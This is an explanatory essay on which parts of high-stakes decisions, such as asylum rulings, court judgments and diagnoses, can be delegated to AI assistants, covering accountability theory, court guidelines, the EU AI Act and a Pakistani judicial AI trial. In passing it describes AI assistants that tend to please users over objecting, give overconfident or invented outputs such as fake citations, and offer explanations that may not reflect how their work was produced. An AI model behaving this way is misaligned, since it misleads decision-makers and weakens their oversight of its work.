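# Which parts of a high-stakes decision can be delegated to AI assistants

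## How a decision breaks into subtasks, and what accountability requires

A high-stakes decision, such as a diagnosis, an audit opinion, a threat assessment or an asylum ruling, is one made by an expert or official that can seriously harm someone if it is wrong. Judges, doctors, auditors, intelligence analysts and civil servants now prepare such decisions with AI assistants, which search for documents, summarise them, draft text and evaluate evidence. A person remains responsible for the result, but people disagree about how much of the work that person may hand over.

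The usual approach is to break the decision into subtasks, which are steps that can be described and assigned separately. Delegating a subtask means giving it to a human or AI assistant and using the result. Some subtasks are reserved, meaning that a rule or professional norm requires the decision-maker to do them in person. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that whoever delegates must not only divide up the task but also settle who has authority over each piece and who answers for it.

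### An asylum claim in seven steps

The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people outside their own country who have a well-founded fear of persecution there because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. The caseworker who decides a claim has to establish what happened to the applicant and what would happen if they went back.

The *Practical Guide on Evidence and Risk Assessment* (2024), from the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA), includes an illustrative applicant who is a human rights lawyer from "country B". Special forces raided her house in January 2022 and killed a cousin. Two more raids followed in 2023. When she filmed a protest at a petrol station, security forces arrested her, held her for two weeks and beat her, and she now faces trial before a military tribunal for resisting arrest and inciting violence. Someone then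 disabled the brakes of her car, and she received an anonymous letter saying she would be less lucky next time. She submits her identity card, passport, lawyer's card and human rights organisation membership card, along with the indictment and the letter.

The work on her claim divides into seven steps: find country information, summarise the interview, check consistency, judge credibility, apply the law, decide, and write reasons.

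Finding country information is mostly retrieval, which means returning existing material without writing new text about it. The caseworker looks for reports on raids by the special forces, military trials of civilians and the treatment of activists. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, publishes country notes for this purpose and updates them about every two years, so the caseworker may need to check what has changed since the last edition. An empty search result proves little because, as the EUAA points out, persecutors try to leave no evidence and often act in regions that journalists and international bodies cannot enter.

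Summarising the interview produces a shorter text that stands in for the record, so it requires choosing what to leave out. This choice matters a great deal because in many claims the applicant's own statements are the only evidence. The lawyer also has six documents, so she is better equipped than most applicants. EU law lets applicants correct mistranslations and misconceptions in the interview report or transcript before the authority decides.

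To check consistency, the caseworker compares the applicant's statements with one another, with the documents and with the country information. Suppose the lawyer dated the second raid to March in her first interview and to May in her second. Software can find that mismatch in seconds, but judging whether it should count against her is harder. The Home Office's *Assessing credibility and refugee status in asylum claims* (2023), which instructs British caseworkers, requires them to separate significant inconsistencies from minor ones, give the applicant a chance to explain, and allow for the effects of trauma and the passage of time on memory.

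Evaluation means judging how good, relevant or strong something is. A credibility judgment is an evaluation of whether to believe a person or source. The Home Office gives caseworkers five indicators of credibility: sufficient detail, internal consistency, consistency with country information, consistency with other evidence, and plausibility. None of them is required. The caseworker decides whether each important fact is more likely than not to be true, and may not use the applicant's general demeanour as evidence, because survivors of the same events may weep or show no emotion when recounting them.

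The caseworker then applies the law. A person who flees prosecution is not normally a refugee, but prosecution can amount to persecution when the authorities use it to victimise someone, so the caseworker has to decide whether the charges against the lawyer do. The caseworker also has to estimate how likely the lawyer is to be harmed on return, which the EUAA treats as a separate piece of fact-finding that comes before the legal analysis.

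The caseworker then grants or refuses protection and writes the reasons, which have to be clear enough for the applicant to challenge a refusal on appeal "in full knowledge of the facts", as the EUAA puts it.

In practice the steps overlap and repeat. Three of the five credibility indicators are forms of consistency, so anyone who checks consistency has already done much of the credibility assessment. The Home Office also tells caseworkers to keep checking that they have picked out the right facts, because the important ones are often hard to identify early on. A caseworker who realises late that the lawyer's membership of her organisation is central must go back to the search and the interview record. Officials also weigh the evidence as a whole, which an assistant that judged each fact separately would not do. They may reject a fact that looked believable by itself because the rest of the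 evidence counts against it, or accept one that at first seemed unlikely.

### The stage model of automation

Researchers who study how people work with machines met the problem of dividing such work decades ago, in settings such as air traffic control. The best-known scheme comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It has four stages:

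- Information acquisition: gathering and registering data.
- Information analysis: combining the data, drawing inferences and making predictions.
- Decision selection: choosing among the options.
- Action: carrying out the choice.

Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. An earlier scale by Sheridan and William Verplank describes ten levels of automation for a decision. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At successively higher levels, it lists options, recommends one, or acts on its recommendation if the human approves. At the highest level, it acts without consulting anyone. An asylum office could therefore automate the search for country information almost completely, let software flag mismatched dates for a caseworker to examine, and keep the choice between grant and refusal fully manual.

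The seven steps of the asylum claim fit the four stages unevenly.

| Step | Closest stage | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Find country information | Information acquisition | Good, once someone has decided what to look for |
| Summarise the interview | Acquisition and analysis | Poor: selecting what to keep already requires a view of what matters |
| Check consistency | Information analysis | Good for finding mismatches, poor for weighing them |
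| Judge credibility | Analysis and decision selection | Poor: accepting or rejecting a fact is a decision in itself |
| Apply the law | Decision selection | Fair: the forecast of risk belongs to analysis |
| Decide | Decision selection | Good |
| Write reasons | Action | Poor: drafting can change the decision |

If the caseworker finds it credible that the security forces beat the lawyer for her human rights work and that someone then tried to kill her, there may be little left to choose at the stage called decision selection. An office that automated "analysis" and kept "decision" for a person could therefore hand over to the AI most of what determines the outcome. Writing down the reasons for a decision can also change it. In a control room, carrying out an action doesn't alter the choice that led to it, but a caseworker who tries to write down why the lawyer's account is unbelievable may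 find that the explanation does not hold, and decide differently.

The model has also been questioned outside asylum decisions. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, accept that models of this kind may not describe how people behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail to match what observers see. Parasuraman and his co-authors had themselves warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A caseworker who receives a finished summary does a different job from one who starts with the transcript, even if both have the same power to decide.

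### What accountability requires

Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it, pass judgement and impose consequences. This definition follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. The article describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, who must justify his or her conduct, and a forum, which judges it.

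If the caseworker refuses the lawyer's claim and the lawyer appeals, the actor is the caseworker or the ministry, and the forum is the tribunal. The letter of reasons begins the account, which the tribunal can test at the hearing. The tribunal can then overturn the refusal, and Bovens counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision among the possible consequences. The same conduct may also come before a line manager, an ombudsman or a parliamentary committee, each with its own criteria.

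Bovens holds that an actor is accountable to a forum only if it may face consequences, because otherwise it is merely volunteering information. Some other scholars would require only that the actor report to the forum and debate with it. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot punish anyone but can expose a failure that parliament then takes up. Transparency alone does not meet Bovens's standard. A ministry that publishes the error rate of its summarising software has informed the public, but no particular body has to examine the figure and demand a justification. Control also differs from accountability, because an order or a financial incentive can direct what officials do without requiring any of them to explain it.

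Legal liability and causal responsibility are often also called accountability. Legal liability is an obligation to compensate for damage, and a ministry can pay compensation without any official explaining the error. Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. An interpreter who turns "March" into "May" may cause a wrongful refusal, yet the tribunal will question the ministry about it. *When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022) quotes a European ethics advisory group that lists causality, accountability and liability as separate aspects of responsibility. The three are still connected. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who describes "assigning causality and responsibility" as part of holding someone to account. A forum that cannot find out where an error arose will therefore struggle to judge anyone's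 conduct.

The third idea is sign-off, the formal act of adopting a decision or document as one's own. The forum can see from a signature whom to question, but the person who signed may be unable to answer. A caseworker who refuses the lawyer's claim after reading only a summary can defend the wording of the refusal, but cannot explain why the summary left out the disabled brakes.

Large organisations had this difficulty long before they had AI. Bovens calls it the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or it can call the official at the top, who then questions the people below. Each middle manager then answers to superiors and holds subordinates to account. A forum can also treat every member as answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks fair only in special cases such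 as small cabinets, or it can judge each person by their own contribution. Medical disciplinary tribunals use this last approach when they try to establish how far one physician's work met professional standards. All of these strategies assume that someone involved can give an account of the work.

### Human assistants and AI assistants

Experts delegated large parts of their decisions well before AI. Law clerks research precedents and draft opinions for judges. Junior doctors take histories from patients whom the senior doctor may see only briefly, and staff auditors examine the invoices behind an audit opinion that a partner signs. Public law has its own rules on when an official may act through a subordinate.

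Training helps make relying on human assistants tolerable, since a senior doctor knows roughly what a second-year doctor can and cannot do. Shared norms also help. For example, a good clerk mentions an awkward precedent without waiting for the judge to ask. The decision-maker can also question the assistant, who has a job and a professional reputation to lose.

These safeguards often failed. Tomašev and colleagues describe the "authority gradient", a term from aviation for differences in rank and experience so large that they impede communication. Seniors give vague instructions because they overestimate what the junior knows, and juniors keep their doubts to themselves. Medical researchers attribute a significant share of errors to how senior practitioners supervise. A fair comparison therefore sets AI assistants beside real human assistants, who are sometimes tired or afraid to speak up.

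An AI assistant may match or exceed a junior's competence at many subtasks, but the senior may lack a reliable sense of where it fails. Tomašev and colleagues call the matching of trust to real ability "trust calibration". They note that AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, so a supervisor loses one of the cues they would use with a person.

Norms partly carry over to AI assistants. Developers train models to follow rules of conduct, and an office can add its own instructions. But Tomašev and colleagues worry about the "zone of indifference", organisation theorists' term for the range of orders a subordinate carries out without critical thought. They argue that for an AI system, this zone includes almost any request that does not trigger a safety filter or contradict the system's instructions. If a caseworker asked for a summary of only the contradictions in the lawyer's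 interview, a conscientious clerk might object that it would mislead the next reader. An AI assistant might object too, but its tendency to please the user makes that less likely.

AI assistants fall furthest short of people when they are questioned about their work. If the caseworker asks why the summary omits the brakes, an assistant will answer. But its answer may not describe what produced the summary because, as Verdicchio and Perin explain, the inner workings of a machine-learning system are too complex for even its programmers to follow. People also invent reasons after the fact, so this is partly a difference of degree. The difference in consequences is more clear-cut, because a clerk can lose a job and a doctor can lose a licence, while an AI assistant has neither.

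Verdicchio and Perin go further and argue that no AI system can bear moral responsibility, because it is not aware of its own capacity to decide, and that treating it as responsible could let the humans around it escape responsibility. By contrast, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders argue that an artificial agent can be a moral agent without having a mind. The outcome of this dispute makes little difference to accountability in Bovens's sense, because a tribunal cannot discipline an assistant. The duty to explain therefore has to rest on the caseworker, the ministry or the company that supplied the system.

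A flaw in a shared AI tool can also recur across a whole caseload, whereas one clerk's blind spot affects only that clerk's files. The Home Office uses two AI tools in every asylum decision, one to summarise cases and one to search policy, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the campaign group Open Rights Group.

How much this matters depends on the subtask. Tomašev and colleagues classify tasks by, among other things, how easily someone can verify the result, whether anyone can undo its effects, and how much success depends on preference. A caseworker can check a citation to a country report by opening it. To check a summary thoroughly, the caseworker has to read the interview it was meant to replace. The caseworker may have no way to check a finding that the lawyer is lying, because the people who know the truth are in country B and the caseworker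 must not contact them. A draft letter is easy to withdraw, but a deportation may be impossible to reverse.

### Four views and four questions

One view, most developed in the courts, is that the work should be divided by kind of task, so assistants may search, summarise and draft, but judgment stays with the judge. A second, strongest in medicine, is that each part should go to whoever performs it better. This is often done through routing, a rule that sends each case or subtask to the AI or to a person. The aim is complementarity, in which the two together decide more accurately than either alone. A third view, from auditing, is that a professional may delegate work if someone can check it. A fourth, rooted in intelligence analysis, is that the work can't be divided cleanly, because preparing a decision already shapes it.

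These views differ on four questions. Do summaries and search results influence their readers' decisions? Does the person in charge catch the assistant's mistakes, or miss them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to overlook what it fails to flag? Should people judge credibility and the weight of evidence themselves, even where a machine might be as accurate? If a human makes the final decision, is anyone still accountable for the parts the assistant did?

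## The view that support tasks can be delegated and judgment cannot: the courts

Courts that separate support from judgment argue mostly from who holds the power to judge, and only partly from how well AI performs.

### Judging as an office

States give the power to judge to particular people. They appoint judges by a set procedure, protect them from dismissal over unpopular rulings, and require them to give reasons that a higher court can review. Someone who goes to court has a right to a decision from one of these judges. Felsky and Eltis (2024), in *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts*, therefore say that no judge may delegate decision-making authority to a law clerk, an administrative assistant or a computer program, "regardless of their capabilities". They wrote the guidelines for the Canadian Judicial Council, a body of chief justices that oversees the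 country's federally appointed judges.

Because of those last words, better AI would not defeat the argument. A clerk who reliably reached better decisions than the judge still could not issue judgments, because nobody appointed the clerk as a judge. The same would be true of an AI model that outscored judges on every test of legal reasoning. Anyone who wants to give it the judge's work has to argue that accuracy should matter more than holding the office, or that the law should create a new office.

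Another argument concerns judicial independence. Felsky and Eltis point out that training data shapes an AI system's output, and that companies or government purchasers may influence which data is chosen. Governments are often parties to court cases. If judges across a country relied on one product to weigh evidence, the ministry that bought it could influence rulings in a way it could not lawfully seek from the judges directly.

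The chief judges of Quebec's courts also make claims about AI itself in their joint guidelines of September 2026, the *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec). They write that generative AI has neither judgment nor conscience, is not accountable to anyone, and cannot understand the human, social and legal context of a case. They add that it merely simulates some forms of human reasoning. This last claim is easy to dispute, but a judge could reject it and still think that only an office-holder may decide. The claim about accountability is harder to dispute, because better reasoning would not give a model a duty to answer to an appeal court.

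Felsky and Eltis still encourage judges to consult law clerks on legal questions, have assistants proofread draft decisions, use spell-checkers and dictate to speech-recognition software, since none of these amounts to deciding. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, similarly accepts AI as a valuable tool for summarising large volumes of material but not as a substitute for the judge (*Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, Scottish Legal News).

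### The Quebec guidelines

In March 2026 the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec court decision cited case law that did not exist. The citations led to suspicion that the judge had used generative AI, but there was no proof. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), the episode helped create a sense of urgency among judges already working on rules.

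The Court of Appeal, the Superior Court, the Court of Québec and the municipal courts announced their common guidelines on 4 September. The chief judges present them as recommendations and say the guidelines do not encourage judges to adopt AI. They note that the courts have no approved and secure generative AI tool of their own, which is one reason for their caution.

The guidelines advise judges not to use generative AI to:

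- reason about the substance of the law;
- analyse facts or fit them into legal categories;
- assess evidence or credibility;
- determine the outcome of a dispute;
- draft, even in part, the passages of a decision that analyse, justify or rule;
- look for outside information that could influence the decision and that the parties have had no chance to debate.

Under a firmer test, judges must not use AI if the purpose or effect is to determine the legal outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or their relevance, or formulate the reasons. Because the test covers effect as well as purpose, a judge who asks only for a translation could fail it if the translation settled how to read a disputed sentence.

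Judges may consider using AI, under strict conditions, to:

- correct, revise, rephrase or translate text that they have already written, except draft judgments;
- do administrative work unconnected with judicial reasoning;
- build a chronology from facts that the judge has already identified;
- produce a "strictly descriptive" summary of testimony, a document or a sequence of events;
- locate information in specified, closed sources, such as a single document, and then check it at the source.

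The exception for draft judgments makes the first item much less useful, because a judge may ask AI to polish a speech or letter but not a ruling.

The chief judges distinguish two kinds of selection in summaries. Descriptive selection reports what someone said or wrote, and in what order, so that a reader can check it against the source. Normative selection decides what is relevant, decisive or credible, and only the judge may do it. Suppose the human rights lawyer from country B appealed to a judge who followed these guidelines. An assistant could list the three raids, the arrest, the beating and the disabled brakes she described, and cite where each appears in the transcript. It could not call the brakes the strongest part of her claim, or leave them out because nobody had identified who disabled them.

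The conditions are strict enough to rule out much of what the list allows. The judge must check everything the tool produces against the notes, recording, transcript or original document. Judges may not give the tool anything that is confidential or identifies a person, and they should not give it notes on a current case. The courts also advise against uploading recordings until they have evaluated a tool for that purpose. Testimony nearly always identifies someone, so a judge must remove names and other identifying details before asking for a summary of it. The chief judges concede that checking may cancel out the time saved.

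Judges also receive an optional eight-step questionnaire about the task, the data, whether the output can be checked, and how the use would look to the public. In one step, judges report whether they formed an analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. Judges who give a doubtful answer are usually advised not to proceed.

### Where the courts disagree

The judiciary of England and Wales accepts summaries more readily. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, lists summarising large bodies of text, preparing presentations and handling emails as potentially useful tasks. It advises against using AI for legal analysis, on the ground that public chatbots do not produce convincing reasoning, and for research that turns up new information the judge cannot verify. Judges can use a summary to find their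 way around a file, but they must still read the underlying documents themselves.

In October 2026 Sir Colin Birss, then the lead judge for AI, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It sets out how the judiciary will test and govern AI tools, which it will adopt "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". AI may not determine outcomes or replace judges' reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion (Scottish Legal News, *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*). Judges may use only approved tools, which must store data in the UK and have web access switched off, and they must review, verify and approve every output they use (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*).

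The English courts have already run pilots on summarising, transcription, redaction, chronologies and document analysis. The Ministry of Justice plans to go further in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*, in Scottish Legal News, describes a planned test in which AI would analyse case material, carry out legal research and identify cases that are ready for trial. Legal research is on the 2025 list of tasks to avoid. That advice was written with public chatbots in mind, so it might not apply to an approved tool that searches a legal database. If so, which tasks are permitted depends partly on the tool and will change as tools improve.

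The Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines are more positive in tone than Quebec's and much less detailed. Felsky and Eltis call language models powerful tools for researching, organising, editing and translating. They set no specific rule on summarising evidence, but they warn that uploading a draft judgment to a free AI editing website has serious implications for privacy. Mach (2026) reported in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* that the Council issued an update in October 2026 to help judges with AI tools and deepfakes. Salyzyn (2026), in the legal ethics column *Summarize This?*, credited the Council for its continuing engagement with the subject.

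The Administrative Office of the US Courts circulated interim guidance on AI to the federal courts in July 2025. The office's director, Robert Conrad, described it that October in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, who had asked about error-filled orders from two federal judges. The guidance permits experiments with AI but cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases. Users are asked to verify all AI-generated content, take particular care with novel legal questions, and consider whether to disclose their use of AI. The guidance also encourages individual courts to set their own policies.

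| Subtask | Quebec (2026) | England and Wales (2025 and 2026) | Canadian Judicial Council (2024) | US federal courts (interim, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising evidence | Only if strictly descriptive | Useful, but judges must read the documents | No specific rule | Local policy |
| Legal research | Only within specified sources | Not recommended, except as a reminder | Named as a strength of AI | Verify, with extra care on novel questions |
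| Drafting or editing a judgment | Barred, including edits to drafts | No specific rule on drafting, but legal analysis not recommended | Proofreading allowed, no specific rule on AI drafting | Local policy |
| Deciding the case | Barred | Barred | Barred | Caution against delegating |

The courts agree most about the decision itself, which few judges would want to delegate anyway, and least about summarising and drafting, where AI could save the most time. If the nature of judging determined which tasks count as support, courts with such similar ideas of a judge's role should have produced more similar lists of those tasks.

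### The version in EU law

The European Union has written a related division into law. Its AI Act places heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, which include helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a concrete set of facts. The list also includes helping officials to examine asylum claims and assessing the reliability of the evidence in those claims.

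Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system has to be intended for at least one of four purposes:

- performing a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detecting patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
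- performing a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption from the high-risk category. The Act's introductory recitals, which guide interpretation but are not themselves binding, list indexing, searching and translating documents as examples of preparatory work. Under Recital 61, which covers courts, AI may support judges' decision-making power but should not replace it, and the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". The same recital keeps purely administrative uses, such as anonymising judgments or helping court staff communicate, out of the high-risk category.

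The EU AI Act is less restrictive than the Quebec chief judges' position. A company may sell European courts a tool that helps judges interpret disputed facts, provided that it meets the Act's duties for high-risk systems, whereas a Quebec judge should not use such a tool at all. The Act's rules also depend mainly on what the maker intends the system to do, while the Quebec chief judges consider its effect when a judge uses it.

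The maker of a tool that summarises testimony would call it preparatory, but that label should not be enough to exempt it if the summaries materially influence the judges who read them. Experiments on how summaries affect their readers therefore matter legally as well as practically.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also set 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports the new dates.

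### What judges do with AI

Researchers at Northwestern University, working with the New York City Bar Association, surveyed US federal judges in December 2025. They chose 502 of 1,738 judges at random and received 112 replies. LawNext reported that 61.6% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 5.4% used one daily and another 17% weekly.

Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by document review at 15.5%. Only 7.3% used AI to summarise text or audio, and 5.5% to prepare timelines. Few judges used it for their rulings: 1.8% had used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and 2.7% to edit them. Another 4.5% used it to "inform decisions" and 1.8%, or about two judges, to "make decisions".

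American judges mostly don't use AI to reach their rulings, as the support-and-judgment view recommends, but they use it most often for legal research, which the English guidance advises against. Many use the AI features built into Westlaw, a legal database, which should be safer than asking a public chatbot, but research with AI still carries risks. One judge's clerk, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for a memo on a question she had already researched, and 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake.

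A quarter of the judges surveyed had no official policy on AI use by their staff, a fifth formally prohibited it, and a third permitted or encouraged it. Some did not know what their clerks were doing with AI. The figures have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and judges with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. A judge who had let AI make a decision would also have good reason not to admit it.

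In Quebec, 22 Superior Court judges volunteered for an AI pilot between December 2025 and March 2026, before the common guidelines appeared. They could not use AI to draft rulings or perform any part of the decision. Mach (2026) reports in *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* that, of those who responded, 89% used it to revise text, 63% to translate, 63% for help with drafting and 53% for legal research. The court documented fewer than ten hallucinations (false or invented outputs) in 893 sessions. In the same period, several judges of Quebec's Court of Appeal tried other legal AI products, and that court barred its judges and staff from using them because of the concerns those judges raised.

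Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and one of the researchers behind the Northwestern survey, describes one case in detail in *Judging AI* (2025). The trial, over a Texas election law, had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. He loaded the record into Merlin, a document-review platform, to find exhibits and testimony that the court's own keyword search would have missed or buried.

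Rodriguez then compared Merlin's summaries with his staff's. When asked how voters cast ballots from their cars, Merlin produced a summary within seconds that drew on several witnesses and linked to the transcript. An intern wrote a more focused account based on one witness's testimony from one day of the trial. Rodriguez thought the intern's version would have been better for pasting into an opinion, and he used Merlin's as a starting point for finding evidence.

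The judge tested drafting only after he had published his ruling on the claim. In the first test, he asked Merlin, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for findings of fact and conclusions of law on whether a restriction on paid canvassing near mail-in ballots violated free speech. Merlin produced 12 pages, of which two or three were relevant. The draft discussed other parts of the law and parties no longer in the case. It applied the same legal standard as the judge, but he suspected this was because the side arguing for it had filed more briefs.

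In the second test, Rodriguez asked for findings of fact only and named the parties and topics to cover. He found the result impressive, with specific and accurate examples of how groups had cut back their work with voters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, so its weak first draft is poor evidence of what current models can do. The change in the instructions is more informative, because Rodriguez writes that he had to "bake some judgments and assumptions" into them. One instruction asked for "factual conclusions showing how" the restriction had limited the groups' speech, although whether it had done so was contested at trial. He had already weighed the evidence, and the assistant gathered support for his conclusion. If he had written the same prompt before deciding, it would have biased the record towards the plaintiffs.

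Rodriguez does not use AI to draft the orders he files, but he uses another product, Clearbrief, to check citations in his draft opinions before publication. A Quebec judge who followed the guidelines could not do this, because they prohibit putting draft judgments into the tool, even though a citation check might have caught the non-existent cases reported by *La Presse*.

### The trial with 1,559 Pakistani judges

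The largest experiment on judicial AI took place in Pakistan's trial courts, where each judge in the study decided about 115 cases a month. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built an assistant called JudgeGPT with the country's judiciary and randomly assigned 1,559 judges, about half of all its trial judges, to three groups:

- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it for judicial work.
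- 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges received the general course without JudgeGPT.

JudgeGPT combined OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a search engine covering about 128,000 court opinions and 943 statutes. For each question, it retrieved the ten best-matching passages, gave them to the model and cited them in footnotes that the judge could open. The targeted training consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures with practical assignments and stressed checking the output against the sources.

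Access alone did little to increase use. Judges with targeted training logged in about 56 more times than the control group and sent about 212 more prompts. Judges with access and the general course logged in only about 10 more times than the control group and sent about 25 more prompts.

Districts resolved more cases where more judges had received the targeted training. Pakistan's records count resolved cases by district, so the researchers compared districts with larger and smaller shares of these judges before and after the training. A district with the median share, around 20%, resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with none, an increase of 6.3% relative to the average district. The judges did not report longer hours or heavier workloads. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, so there was no sign that losing parties objected more to the extra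 decisions.

The researchers also collected roughly 4,000 opinions the judges wrote before and after the training. A GPT model compared pairs of opinions by the same judge, with no indication of which came later, and scored them on clarity, facts and legal reasoning. It rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model's ratings 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73%). Length and readability barely changed, and the researchers found little evidence of new bias in how opinions discussed women or religion.

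These results make it hard to argue that AI assistance must damage a court's work, but they do not show how it affects accuracy. An appeal rate measures how often people contest decisions, and many litigants cannot afford to contest a wrong one. Higher courts have not yet reviewed enough of the cases to show how many they will reverse. The quality scores measure how well a decision is written and reasoned, which a drafting tool can improve even when the judge has believed the wrong witness. The case records cover only about nine months after the first judges' training, and the researchers did not estimate how JudgeGPT combined with the general course affected output.

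The trial also gives weaker support for separating tasks than it may seem to. Judges used JudgeGPT mainly for legal research and writing, and detection software found more AI-generated text in the opinions of judges who had access, although the estimate for the targeted-training group was uncertain. Some of the gain may therefore come from drafting that Quebec's guidelines would bar. The trial did not compare judges restricted to support tasks with judges who used AI freely, so it cannot show the benefits or drawbacks of that restriction. The targeted training did steer judges towards improving and summarising text and away from open-ended legal questions. The researchers favour this shift partly because answers to open-ended questions are harder to verify, which is a practical reason that does not depend on a judge's office being special.

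### Vague categories and the advice to refrain

The obvious objection to this view is that the line between support and judgment is vague. Even a descriptive summary requires deciding what matters enough to include. When revising a draft, an assistant that changes "the witness gave a short answer" to "the witness gave an evasive answer" has assessed credibility while appearing to correct style. Search also requires judging relevance, since JudgeGPT's ten passages were the ones its method ranked highest.

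The distinction between support and judgment is also hard to reconcile with the different treatment of clerks and AI. Judges have long regarded their clerks' drafting, including the analytical parts of opinions, as support. Quebec's chief judges advise against letting AI do the same drafting. They can't justify this by calling drafting judgment, because clerks would then have to stop too. They need to rely on differences between clerks and AI, such as a clerk's duty of confidentiality and ability to explain a draft under questioning. Those are good reasons for caution, but they concern the assistant rather than the task, and some of them could weaken as courts acquire secure tools that show their sources.

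Defenders can answer part of the objection. Legal categories often have unclear boundaries and still settle most cases, and asking an AI whether the lawyer from country B is lying is clearly a request for judgment. Courts can also make some of the boundaries clearer. British Columbia's Court of Appeal, according to Mach, allows its clerks to use a search tool that returns a list of linked cases rather than a memo with analysis. The clerks may use AI-generated case summaries to find their way around a case but may not cite them. Quebec's rule on chronologies similarly has the judge identify the facts before the assistant puts them in order.

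The Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec advise judges who are in doubt to refrain from using AI. This sacrifices efficiency where the rules are vague, which is reasonable when an error could deprive someone of their liberty or their children. But litigants wait longer for a decision if judges turn down help that would have been harmless. In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), the lawyer Dmitry Shniger complains that the guidelines list prohibitions without telling judges how to use the technology properly.

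The advice also works only for judges who notice a reason for doubt. A summary that leaves out the disabled brakes may read well, and the judge who relies on it will feel no need to refrain. The question about forming an analysis before consulting the tool protects better, because a judge who has already read the transcript can see what is missing. In Quebec that step is part of the questionnaire, which judges may adapt or ignore.

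## The view that each part should go to whoever does it better: medicine

Many researchers in medicine think hospitals should measure whether people or computer programs do each part of the work better and assign it on that basis, including parts that once seemed to need a doctor's judgment. They reason that a woman whose cancer goes unnoticed suffers the same harm whether a radiologist or a program missed it. Quebec's chief judges, by contrast, would have judges weigh the evidence themselves even if an assistant could do it more accurately.

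Doctors make enough mistakes for the choice to matter. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites estimates that diagnostic errors affect about 12 million adult outpatients in the United States each year, and that such errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) reports that the UK has 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs. Given this shortage, a rule that only doctors may read scans can make patients wait longer.

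Some radiologists would divide the work much as the courts do, with AI handling the paperwork and doctors reading the images. In *AI Reads First*, Blackstone (2026) replies to two of them that "paperwork never missed a cancer". Blackstone thinks AI can do the most good in reading images, because that is where doctors make their errors. The argument may also apply beyond images, since in one randomised trial using written cases, GPT-4 working alone outscored doctors who could consult it.

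The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve what an AI system produces (BMJ Future Health, 2026). People who want to allocate work by performance do not object to review, but they want evidence that it helps. If doctors who check the AI's readings introduce as many errors as they correct, review adds cost and delay without making patients safer overall.

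### Comparing expected harm

The allocation rule compares three arrangements for each type of case: AI alone, a doctor alone, and AI with a doctor's review. For each arrangement, the hospital multiplies the rate of each kind of error by the harm that error does, adds up the results, and then adds the cost of the doctor's time:

expected harm per case = (p₁ × c₁) + (p₂ × c₂) + … + r

Here p is the probability of one kind of error, c is its cost, and r is the cost of having a doctor read or review the case, which is zero when the AI works alone. The hospital chooses the arrangement with the lowest total.

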